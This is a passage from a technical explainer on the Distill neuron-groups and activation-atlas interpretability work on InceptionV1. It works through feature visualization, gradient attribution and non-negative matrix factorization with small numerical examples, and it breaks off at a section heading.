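# Neuron groups and activation atlases in the Distill interpretability work of 2018 and 2019

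## What the two articles studied and why single neurons were not enough

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, called neurons, that combine the numbers from the layer before. Training sets the strength of the connections. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should detect, so finding out what neurons do is a separate research problem, called interpretability. Between 2017 and 2020, a small, overlapping group of researchers at Google and OpenAI published a series of interpretability articles in the online journal Distill. Most of the articles study a single network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier that won the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2014. It scores a photograph against 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever" and "fireboat".

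Two of the articles studied units larger than the single neuron. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (6 March 2018), Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few parts, to merge the hundreds of detectors in a layer into a few groups for one image at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (6 March 2019, cited by Distill as *Activation Atlas*), Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson and Olah averaged responses from a million images into a map and drew a picture for each cell.

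Four people wrote both articles. Olah and Satyanarayan were at Google Brain for the first. By the time of the second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert had moved to OpenAI, while Carter, Armstrong and Johnson were at Google. The work's history goes back to 2015, when Mordvintsev built interface demonstrations that combined pictures of neurons with their activations. That was also the year of DeepDream, the Google program that became famous for its hallucinatory images.

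The word "circuits", for a set of detectors and the weights that connect them, came later. It dates in Distill from 10 March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of short articles on the subject. Olah had already used the word in the title of a keynote on 21 October 2019, "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks", listed in the programme of a workshop at IEEE VIS (2019), a visualization conference in Vancouver. Three of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* (Olah, Schubert and Carter) had co-written both of the earlier articles. By then they had gone back to studying neurons one at a time, so their earlier reasons for looking beyond single neurons need to be stated exactly.

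### A layer as a cube of numbers

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position of the image. Its main part is a sequence of nine blocks, which the Distill articles label mixed3a to mixed5b. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the first block has 256 channels, most of the middle ones have 512, and the last has 1,024.

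When an image goes through the network, every channel produces one number, called an activation, at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats these activations as a cube with two axes for position and a third for the channel. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network, lists 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels for the block that Distill calls mixed4a, which makes 100,352 activations for a single photograph. None of them is negative, because every convolution in the network ends in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

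There are three ways to slice the cube. A single cell is one channel at one position. One channel across all positions gives a 14-by-14 heat map, which shows where in the photograph that detector fired. All the channels at one position give a list of 512 numbers, the activation vector, which records everything the layer detected at that spot. The articles use "neuron" in different senses. In 2018 it meant a single cell, but elsewhere in the series it usually means a channel, since the same detector runs at all 196 positions. The channel sense is more useful for most purposes.

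Each way of dividing the activations has a drawback. An activation vector at the dog's ear mixes the response to the ear with responses to fur, the background and whatever else is in view. Summing a channel over all positions shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not where it fired. Treating neurons separately loses no information, but leaves a hundred thousand of them to examine.

### Turning a number into a picture

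An activation is close to useless on its own. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), a Google research blog post announcing the Distill article of the same title, gives the example that even an expert is not helped by being told "neuron 538 fired a little bit". Feature visualization pairs the number with a picture. Both articles rely on the method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

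The researcher first chooses an objective, which is the quantity to make large. It may be the activation of one channel at one position, a channel's activation summed over all positions, or the score for a class. The researcher then feeds the network an image of random noise and uses the same calculus as training to work out how a small change to each part of the image would change the objective. The researcher alters the image slightly to increase the objective, then repeats the process with the new image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

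Adjusting an image's pixels directly to excite a neuron fills the image with fine-grained noise that strongly excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used two remedies together. Before each step, they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. These changes disrupt patterns that work only when every pixel is exactly in place. They also optimized the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled to equal energy and with the colours decorrelated. Each picture took 2,560 steps. They could not say whether the second remedy only speeds up the search or also leads to different pictures.

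They left a stronger remedy, a learned model of what photographs look like, out of their standard method. Such a model gives far more realistic pictures, but then nobody can be sure which parts come from the classifier and which from the added model. Without one, everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire, or at least did not reduce its firing, but the picture shows only one extreme case. To see more of a neuron's range, the three authors optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them.

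The same method works for a combination of neurons. The objective becomes the dot product h · v, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, where h is the activation vector and v is a list of weights, one per channel. The list v is a direction, and a single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used the pictures of individual channels to build what it calls a semantic dictionary, which sorts them by how strongly each channel fired at a given position in a photograph.

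### Estimating what a neuron did to the answer

A picture shows what a unit responds to. Whether the response affected the network's answer is a separate matter, and the methods that estimate it go by the name of attribution. Both articles use a simple one. The class score before the network converts scores into probabilities is the logit, and the attribution of channel i to class c is its activation times the gradient, the rate at which the logit rises as that activation rises:

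$$\text{attribution}_{i,c} = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}{\partial h_i}$$

In a made-up example with one position and two channels, the floppy-ear channel has activation 3, and each extra unit would raise the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.5. The wheel channel has activation 2, and each extra unit would lower the logit by 0.25. The attributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5, so the position contributes 1.0 in total. The same calculation works for any part of the activation vector. A component with all of the ear activation and half of the wheel activation, (3, 1), receives 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The method suits neuron groups because attributions scale and add in the same way as activations.

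The estimate is exact if everything between the layer and the logit is linear. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* points out that this holds for mixed5b, the last block. For earlier layers the estimate is an approximation and can be badly wrong. Suppose the later layers compute the smaller of two activations a and b, which ReLU units can do as a − ReLU(a − b), so that the logit depends on both features being present. With activations 3 and 2, the logit is 2. Slightly increasing the first activation doesn't change the logit, so the first channel has zero gradient and zero attribution, and the second channel gets all the attribution. Yet deleting the first channel would reduce the logit to 0.

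*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) raised the possibility that the whole idea of attribution is flawed, because an output can depend on interactions between inputs. It answered that adjacent layers have an essentially linear relation, and that over longer stretches, attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. The linear relation is a fact about the architecture, but the claim about consistency is an impression from use, and the article gave no figures for it. The article also treated its attribution method as replaceable. Its maps of which positions mattered required smoothed gradients, because InceptionV1's pooling steps, which pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, make the gradients noisy.

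### What the 2017 article found about neurons and directions

*Feature Visualization* consists mostly of pictures of single neurons, many of them easy to name. Partway through, however, it shows that unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, which is clear from a set of deliberately different optimized pictures but not from a single one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, had already reported hidden units in the later layers of a classifier whose optimized picture kept coming out as the same hybrid, in one case a yellow dog and a bathtub.

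Neurons are the axes of a space with one dimension per channel. If the neuron is the wrong unit, the obvious alternative is some other direction in that space. Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether the axes are special.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an older image classifier. They collected the held-out images that most activated each of several units, then did the same for random directions in activation space. In both cases the images looked coherent, such as digits with the same loop or photographs with a common subject. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that individual units have no special role. However, they judged the images by eye, and people easily find something in common among ten pictures.

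In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted matches between units and visual concepts instead of judging units by eye. They counted how many distinct concepts matched some unit in a layer of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, then rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer and changes only which directions count as units, so if every direction were equally meaningful, the count should have stayed about the same. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested, and that for most concepts a single unit was a better match than the best direction after rotation.

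This is better evidence than the image rows, though the count misses any direction that tracks something outside the list of labelled concepts. The result also does not hold in every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a follow-up that used the same kind of test, found the reverse in two more recent designs. Inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50, and in ConvNeXt, the share of interpretable units tended to rise as the directions tested were rotated away from the neurons, which the paper called surprising.

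The 2017 article reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. It bases this on its authors' experience and gives no rates, and it notes that the random directions in its figure were picked by hand.

Deliberately chosen directions did better. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, and optimizing for the sum, produced a black-and-white mosaic. The three authors could also move gradually from one neuron to another and watch the picture change. These cases show that some combinations make sense, but not which ones to look at in a layer with 512 channels. The authors wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether especially meaningful ones existed at all.

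### Too much to read, and never acting alone

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) uses GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Its case for grouping neurons is mainly about their number, rather than about neurons that respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. Hundreds of channels per layer can overwhelm a reader, and there are tens of thousands of individual neurons. Tracing all the channels that each affect the answer slightly would take hours for one image. Many channels also fire together, and many others hardly fire at all. For example, several channels detect floppy ears that differ a little in droopiness, length and surroundings. For someone who wants to know why the network chose "Labrador retriever", one entry for ears is usually enough.

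The article calls this aim "human-scale" and acknowledges that any grouping loses information. As a second advantage, the authors say the groups seem more meaningful to them than the channels and positions one gets by cutting the cube along its axes. They do not base this argument on neurons that respond to unrelated things, which they discuss only near the end, when considering how far to trust the interfaces. There they report finding many neurons without a clean meaning, including "poly-semantic" ones that respond to a mixture such as cats and cars. They suggest either showing a neuron's several meanings with deliberately varied pictures or rotating the semantic dictionary to separate its components. The second suggestion, which would change the axes, gets only a single clause.

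A neuron group works as a summary for a busy reader if it keeps the important part of what the channels did on that image. Treating groups, rather than neurons, as the basic unit would also require evidence that the network itself works in terms of groups. Whether the number of neurons is a problem depends on the reader too. When Distill introduced the circuits articles in 2020, it said InceptionV1 had around 10,000 neurons and described that as a number a group effort could tackle.

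In 2019, Carter and his co-authors made a different argument. They granted that pictures of all the neurons would in theory give the overall view of a network that they wanted. But in practice, they wrote, "neurons are rarely used by the network in isolation", and may be hard to understand that way. They compared neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, which provide a basis for English but reveal much less than common words do about what English can express. OpenAI similarly described the new method as a move from individual neurons to the space they jointly represent.

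This claim is about how the network works, whereas the 2018 argument was mostly about the reader. It also suggests an answer to a problem that *Feature Visualization* left open, which was how to find the combinations of neurons that matter. One can collect the combinations that occur when the network processes photographs, and the atlas does this on a large scale. However, the article gives no measurements to support the claim, such as how many neurons take part in a typical response or how often one neuron alone decides anything.

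The comparison of neurons with letters is also imperfect. A letter means nothing by itself, whereas the 2018 article had shown neurons that stand for floppy ears and dog snouts. In the 2019 article, the atlas was supposed to show the words, but in the conclusion it reveals "a machine-learned alphabet for images", made of simple concepts that combine into more complex ones. Carter (2019) used the same phrase in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the announcement on Google's blog.

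## Factorizing one image's activations into neuron groups

The 2018 method finds a few combinations of channels that together approximate a layer's activations for one photograph. Olah and his co-authors published code for it in Lucid, their open-source library for visualizing neural networks. Their neuron-groups notebook applies the method to mixed4d, a block in the middle of InceptionV1, using a photograph of a dog and a cat and another of flowers.

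### From a cube to two small tables

For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, mixed4d has 14 by 14 positions. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* lists 528 channels for the block, which come from four parallel branches of 112, 288, 64 and 64. The cube therefore holds 196 × 528 = 103,488 activations.

The procedure starts by flattening the cube into a matrix A with 196 rows, one activation vector per position, and 528 columns. Flattening discards the layout of the photograph. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied the same factorization to other image classifiers and pointed out that shuffling the rows would not change the outcome. So if a heat map later shows a compact blob over the dog's head, the reason is that neighbouring positions had similar activation vectors, not that the method favours compact regions. The vectors are similar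 partly because they are computed from overlapping pieces of the photograph.

Next the researcher picks a number of groups, k, and searches for two smaller matrices without negative entries: S, with 196 rows and k columns, and H, with k rows and 528 columns. Their product should be as close to A as possible in squared error:

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{p,i} \Big( A_{pi} - \sum_{g=1}^{k} S_{pg} H_{gi} \Big)^2$$

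Here p runs over positions, i over channels and g over groups. Row g of H holds 528 weights, one per channel. It is a direction in the sense of the previous section, so feature visualization can draw a picture of it. Column g of S holds 196 numbers, one per position, and arranging them in a 14-by-14 grid gives a heat map of where the group is active in the photograph. A neuron group consists of this row and column. Multiplying the column by the row gives a 196-by-528 table of activations, and the tables for all k groups add up to the approximation SH.

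With six groups, S has 1,176 entries and H has 3,168, for a total of 4,344 numbers, about one twenty-fourth of the 103,488 in the original table. Each further group adds 724 numbers, so with 143 groups the factorization would be larger than the table. The greater benefit is to the reader, who has six pictures and six heat maps to examine instead of 528 of each.

The factorization chooses those six groups to minimize squared error. A channel with activations ten times as large as another's contributes a hundred times as much to the total, so the groups mainly capture the most active channels. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" accepts that channels with little activity can drop out of a high-level overview. But this is a risk when one of those channels strongly influences the network's answer, because the formula doesn't take later layers into account.

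### A case small enough to check by hand

Take an invented layer with three channels and a photograph with only four positions. Channel 1 responds to floppy ears, channel 2 to dark rounded shapes and channel 3 to wheels. The activations are the rows (2,1,0), (4,2,0), (0,1,3) and (2,2,3), and they factor exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

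The ear group has channel weights (2,1,0) and the heat map 1, 2, 0, 1. The wheel group has weights (0,1,3) and the heat map 0, 0, 1, 1. At the fourth position, where perhaps the dog sits in front of a car, both heat maps have the value 1, so the groups' weights add up to (2,2,3).

The dark-shape channel belongs to both groups. Its activation of 2 at the fourth position splits into 1 for the ear and 1 for the wheel. A method that assigned each channel to only one group would have to put it with either the ears or the wheels. Sharing channels between groups could help with neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. In a photograph with both a cat and a car, one group might combine that unit with fur channels and another might combine it with car channels, so each group's picture would show the unit with related channels.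 A companion Lucid notebook includes the suggestion that neuron groups "may work better for networks where meaningful ideas are more entangled", but no test of it.

Two properties of this small case hold for every factorization of this kind. First, the scale of a group is arbitrary. Doubling the ear weights to (4,2,0) and halving the heat map to 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5 gives the same product and therefore the same error. Second, the heat map and the picture measure slightly different things. The heat map shows how much of the ear group the sum needs in addition to the wheel group, whereas feature visualization looks for an image whose activations have a large dot product with the ear group's weights, regardless of the other groups. At the third position, which is pure wheel, the heat map for ears is 0, but the dot product with the ear weights is (0,1,3) · (2,1,0) = 1 because both groups include the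 dark-shape channel.

### How a solver finds the groups

No formula gives the best S and H directly. If S stays fixed, finding the best H is an easy problem with one valley, and the same holds the other way round, but the joint problem can have many valleys. Solvers therefore alternate. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave the best-known rules for doing so. In the notation used here, with the multiplication ∘ and the division carried out entry by entry, the rules are

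$$H \leftarrow H \circ \frac{S^\top A}{S^\top S H}, \qquad S \leftarrow S \circ \frac{A H^\top}{S H H^\top}$$

For each weight in H, the numerator measures how much of the group's pattern the real activations contain, and the denominator measures how much the current reconstruction contains. If the reconstruction contains too little, the ratio exceeds 1 and the weight grows; if it contains too much, the weight shrinks. When SH equals A, every ratio is 1 and the update changes nothing. Each step multiplies one non-negative number by another, so no entry can become negative.

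Lee and Seung also derived the rule from gradient descent, which adds a small step to each weight and requires tuning the step size. Setting each weight's step size to H/(SᵀSH) turns the addition into the multiplication above. Gradient descent with steps that large can increase the error, but Lee and Seung proved that this update never does. Their proof constructs, at each step, a simpler function that is never below the error and equals it at the current point, then shows that the update minimizes that function.

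In the invented layer, if S is held at its correct values and every weight in H starts at 1, the squared error is initially 16. When the rule is applied to the ear group's weight on channel 1, the numerator is 12 and the denominator is 7, so the weight becomes 1.71. The full first update gives ear weights of (1.71, 1.00, 0.43) and wheel weights of (0.67, 1.00, 2.00), and the error falls to 3.24. A second update gives (1.88, 1.00, 0.28) and (0.44, 1.00, 2.71), with an error of 0.85. Further updates bring the weights closer to (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), but the weights that should be 0 never reach it exactly. A real run would alternate between updating H and updating S.

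The paper's notebook most likely used a different solver. It runs the factorization through ChannelReducer, a wrapper around the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and passes only the number of groups and the name of the method, so the other settings should be the library's defaults. For versions from about that date, the scikit-learn documentation for `sklearn.decomposition.NMF` lists those defaults as squared error, no penalty on large weights, at most 200 iterations and a coordinate descent solver. The documentation for `sklearn.decomposition.non_negative_factorization` describes that solver as a fast form of hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS).

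HALS works on one group at a time. It subtracts all the other groups from A, asks which channel weights would best explain what remains given the group's current heat map, and replaces any negative answer by zero. In symbols, with R for the remainder, s for the group's column of S and h for its row of H:

$$h \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{s^\top R}{s^\top s}\Big)$$

It then does the same for the heat map and moves on. From the same starting point as before, one pass over the two rows of H gives ear weights (1.83, 1.00, 0.33) and wheel weights (0.08, 1.00, 2.83), with an error of 0.76, which is lower than the error after two rounds of the multiplicative rule. In larger comparisons, both *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) and *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) report that HALS does much better in practice than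 Lee and Seung's updates. They also report that a group can collapse to zero if the initial matrices have the wrong scale, so a user who asked for six groups would get only five.

### What principal component analysis gives instead

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to compress a table of numbers, and it minimizes the same squared error. It allows negative numbers, and it requires the patterns to be perpendicular to one another. Applied to the invented layer with two components, in the form that Collins and his co-authors set beside non-negative factorization, it also reproduces the table exactly:

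| | Ear channel | Dark-shape channel | Wheel channel | Strength at positions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, ear group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| NMF, wheel group | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| PCA, component 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.97, 3.93, 1.88, 3.85 |
| PCA, component 2 | 0.54 | −0.01 | −0.84 | 1.06, 2.13, −2.54, −1.48 |

Component 1 blends all three channels and is strong everywhere. Component 2 represents ears minus wheels. Neither matches anything in the photograph. At the first position, which contains an ear and no wheel, component 1 adds about 0.90 to the wheel channel and component 2 subtracts the same amount. Lee and Seung describe PCA as relying on such cancellations, and Collins et al. say these make single components hard to interpret. The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Reversing all the signs of component 2 and of its strengths leaves the sum unchanged, so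 a reader would need two pictures of it, one for ears and one for wheels.

Most statistical software subtracts each channel's average before running PCA. scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)* explains that this step is the only difference between PCA and the uncentred version in the table. Centring does not fix the components here, which become (0.68, 0.10, −0.72) and (0.59, 0.51, 0.63). A strength of zero then means "average for this photograph", whereas zero in the heat map means "absent".

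Clustering, which Lee and Seung call vector quantization, is at the opposite extreme from PCA. It assigns each position to exactly one prototype, so it would need a separate prototype for the fourth position, where ear and wheel occur together. Non-negative factorization allows mixtures but not subtraction, which is enough to recover the two parts in the invented layer.

The restriction has a price. In the invented layer the price is zero, because any non-negative table of rank two splits exactly into two non-negative groups. From rank three on, this can fail. Consider four positions and four channels:

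$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The last row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so PCA needs only three components to reproduce the table. Non-negative factorization needs four groups to reproduce it exactly, because no group can contribute to more than one of these four activations: channel 1 at position 1, channel 3 at position 2, channel 2 at position 3 and channel 4 at position 4. For example, a group that contributed to the first two would also add to channel 3 at position 1, where the true activation is zero, and no other group could subtract that amount. The same problem arises for every other pair.

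In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and his co-authors wrote that groups without negative weights represent the activations less efficiently but, in their experience, seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful". This trade-off seems reasonable for a method meant to produce groups that people can interpret. They did not report how much reconstruction accuracy they lost or how often people found the groups easier to name. Other researchers later published measured comparisons of factorization methods.

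### How many groups

The notebook's function uses six groups by default. Its examples use six for the dog and cat and five for the flowers, with no reason given for either number.

Adding groups never increases the smallest possible error. In the invented layer, the squared activations add up to 52. A single group, with weights proportional to (0.73, 0.51, 0.46), leaves an error of 14.3, about 27 per cent of that total. This group has the same pattern as the first principal component, because the best single pattern for a table without negative numbers never needs a negative weight. Two groups leave no error. Three groups also leave none, but they can simply be the three channels, each with its own activation map, in which case the factorization summarizes nothing. The same would be possible in mixed4d with 528 groups. With 196 groups, the factorization could instead return the positions,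 with one group per activation vector. Small values of k are useful because they rule out both outcomes.

Collins and his co-authors showed the effect of raising the number of groups by factorizing the activations of the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, on a set of photographs of a gymnast. A single group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three also separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth covered the beam. They interpreted this as a hierarchy in the network's representation. They also noted that a single group might cover the background instead of the object.

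Neuron groups can change when k, the number of groups, changes, whereas the fifth principal component is the same whether one computes five components or fifty. In the invented layer, the single group is a blend of ears, dark shapes and wheels, and it disappears when k rises to 2. If someone runs the notebook with five groups and then with six, the six may all be new. A statement such as "the network has an ear group here" therefore holds only for a given value of k, and it is sensible to check which groups persist at neighbouring values.

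### Whether another run would find the same groups

Even at a fixed k, a different run might return different groups. The solver may reach a different local minimum with a different reconstruction, or the same reconstruction may split into groups in more than one way.

The invented layer has only one split, apart from changes of scale and order, which is what mathematicians mean when they call a factorization identifiable, as in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). Small changes to the activations destroy this property. Let the wheel channel fire weakly on ears and the ear channel weakly on wheels, so that the rows become (2,1,1), (4,2,2), (1,1,3) and (3,2,4). The obvious groups are (2,1,1) and (1,1,3), with the same heat maps as before. But the groups (5,2,0) and (0,1,5) reproduce the table just as exactly:

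| | Ear group | Ear heat map | Wheel group | Wheel heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | (2,1,1) | 1, 2, 0, 1 | (1,1,3) | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Another solution | (5,2,0) | 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | (0,1,5) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

The top row shows no wheel at the first two positions, while the bottom row shows some at every position. The error is zero for both, so it can't be used to choose between them, but which row a reader sees would affect where they think the network detected a wheel.

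A strict condition called separability rules this out. For the heat maps, it requires that every group occur alone in at least one position. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to the analysis of satellite and aerial images, where the pure-pixel assumption holds that each material on the ground has some pixel showing only that material. For the channel weights, separability requires that every group have a channel that no other group uses. The original invented layer meets both conditions. The ear group has the first position and the ear channel to itself, and the wheel group has the third position and the wheel channel. In the altered version, the top row of the table violates the channel condition and the bottom row violates the position condition.

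Real data rarely satisfy separability on both sides, according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022). Huang and colleagues proved in 2014 that a weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", is enough. Each row of S and each column of H is a point with k non-negative coordinates. Separability requires some of these points to lie on every axis. The weaker condition requires roughly that the points spread out far enough to enclose a round cone that touches all the walls of the non-negative region. With two groups, the cone fills the whole region and the two conditions are the same. The cone shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows, so many data sets should satisfy the weaker condition, according to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018).

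This is mildly encouraging for six groups over 528 channels. But the theorem, as *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states it, concerns an exact factorization whose number of groups equals the rank of the table, and six groups only approximate the activations of mixed4d. The theorem can show that a given reconstruction SH can be factored in only one way, but not that a second run would produce the same reconstruction. *Randomized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes the problem of finding a reconstruction as nonconvex and ill-posed, with no guarantee of an exact or unique solution.

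The starting point therefore matters, and according to scikit-learn's user guide it greatly affects how well the method performs. With random starts, one would run the factorization several times and keep the run with the smallest error. When the notebook was published, the library's default was a calculated start called NNDSVD, which builds the first S and H from the positive parts of a decomposition closely related to PCA. This largely removes chance from the result but doesn't guarantee the best one. A user who gets the same six groups every time also has no reason to suspect that others might fit equally well.

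The default start in scikit-learn has also changed. The NNDSVD start contains many zeros, and from version 1.1 the library replaces them with the average of the data unless the user asks otherwise, according to scikit-learn's *NMF*. Factorizing the same activations with a current version therefore begins the search from a different place than in 2018, which alone could change the groups. The notebook contains no comparison of different starts.

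### The dog and the cat

For the photograph of a dog and a cat, the notebook computes the activations of mixed4d, factorizes them into six groups and sorts the groups from left to right by where their heat maps peak. It then produces three outputs for each group.

The icon is an 80-by-80-pixel feature visualization of the group's direction, made from the channel weights alone. The photograph affects it only through the factorization that produces those weights, so an icon that looks like a dog's ear is evidence about the weights, not a copy of the ear in the photograph.

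The heat map is the group's column of S, reshaped into a 14-by-14 square and tinted in the group's colour. The notebook divides all six maps by the same number, the 99th percentile of all entries in S, so they share one brightness scale. Within a map, the group is more active where the map is brighter, but brightness can't be safely compared between maps, because the squared error doesn't determine each group's scale and the notebook doesn't fix it. A group could look faint only because the solver gave it large channel weights and small heat map values.

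The attributions cover two class scores. The notebook applies the activation-times-gradient estimate to every entry in a group's table of activations and adds up the results:

$$\text{attribution}_{g,c} = \sum_{p,i} S_{pg}\, H_{gi}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}{\partial A_{pi}}$$

The arbitrary scale does no harm here, because it cancels in the product of S and H. The notebook prints two rows of six numbers. The table gives them rounded, together with the differences and sums:

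| Group, from left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Labrador minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Sum | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

The two leftmost groups in the photograph account for nearly all the support for "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat", and the two rightmost groups do the reverse. This pattern is expected if the dog is on the left and the cat is on the right. The method produced it without any labels for the parts of the picture.

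The last column is useful because the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising both logits by the same amount leaves the odds between the two animals unchanged. Group 4 adds about 0.7 to both, so it does almost nothing to decide between them. It may still help both against the other 998 classes, for instance if it covers fur, but the notebook doesn't calculate any of those. Group 3 lowers both logits but lowers the cat's by more, so it favours the Labrador over the cat, even though the −1.20 on its own looks like evidence against the dog.

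It is tempting to treat the sum of a column as the network's score for the class. Three things stand between them.

The six groups leave out part of the activations, A − SH. The groups' attributions add up to the attribution of the reconstruction SH, while the attribution of the whole layer also includes A − SH multiplied by the same gradient. This extra attribution can be large even when the squared error is small, because a small misfit in a channel with a large gradient can matter more than a large misfit in a channel that has little effect on the later layers. The notebook prints neither the extra attribution nor the squared error, though scikit-learn stores the error with every fitted factorization and one line of code would have displayed it.

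For each class, the logit equals the whole layer's attribution plus a constant that depends on which ReLU units are active. This is because InceptionV1, from mixed4d to the output, consists of convolutions with ReLU, pooling steps and a final linear layer, so the logit changes linearly with small changes in the activations. For example, if the logit were ReLU(a − 1) and the activation a were 3, the logit would be 2, the gradient 1 and the attribution 3, so the constant would be −1. The sum of −0.17 for "tiger cat" therefore does not mean that its logit was negative.

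An attribution also does not measure how much the logit would fall without the group, as the earlier example of the smaller of two activations showed. The notebook does not test this by deleting a group and rerunning the network.

Each entry in the table may also combine positive and negative terms that partly cancel. Group 4's 0.71 is the sum of up to 103,488 products, and it could come from contributions of 0.71 with nothing to offset them, or from 5 at one end of the photograph and −4.29 at the other. The notebook's function has an option to substitute the smoothed gradients used for the maps of positions, but the call for the groups doesn't use it, so these numbers also include noise from the pooling steps. Summing over many positions may average out much of that noise.

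For the flowers, the notebook asks for no classes, and the result is five icons and five heat maps with no attributions.

### Why the groups belong to one photograph

Olah and his co-authors wrote that reusing the groups on another image "would not be effective" and that every image needs its own factorization, but they did not report an experiment testing this. Reuse can fail because H is the set of channel weights that best fits 196 particular activation vectors, and it can fit others poorly.

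A fitted scikit-learn model can keep H fixed and calculate heat maps for new data, but those heat maps can miss strong activations. Suppose the invented layer has a fourth channel, which responds to water and is silent throughout the photograph of the dog and the car. Its column in A is all zeros, so both groups give it a weight of zero. If only the water channel fires at some position in a photograph of a harbour, with activation 5, no combination of the ear and wheel groups can reproduce any of that activation. Both heat maps are blank there, and a reader would conclude that the layer detected nothing at a position where it responded strongly.

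A second, less visible failure occurs because the groups record only which channels fired together in one photograph. In the dog's photograph, ears always came with dark rounded shapes, in the ratio 2 to 1. If a pale dog in another photograph produces the activations (3,0,0), the best available description is 1.2 times the ear group, or (2.4, 1.2, 0). This understates the ear and includes a dark rounded shape that the network did not detect. In a layer with 528 channels, a group from a single photograph can merge floppy ears with the fur colour, the lighting or the sofa behind the dog if these happened to occur at the same positions. The factorization can't separate them because it has no information from other photographs.

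This limits what researchers can learn about the network from a group. A channel is the same detector in every photograph, so researchers can collect hundreds of images that excite it and check their first impression of it. Group 2 of the dog and cat photograph has no counterpart among the groups for the flowers, and its number reflects only its place from left to right. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) describes its groups as a small number of directions to explain individual examples, and points to other researchers' work on "globally" meaningful directions as more helpful for understanding several examples at a time or for comparing models. Factorizing many photographs together is one way to look for such directions.

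## Choosing what to factorize and over how many images

The neuron-groups notebook factorizes a matrix of activations from a single photograph. Factorizing a different quantity, or using different images, changes the groups, because the solver can only approximate the matrix it is given.

### Activations, gradients or attributions

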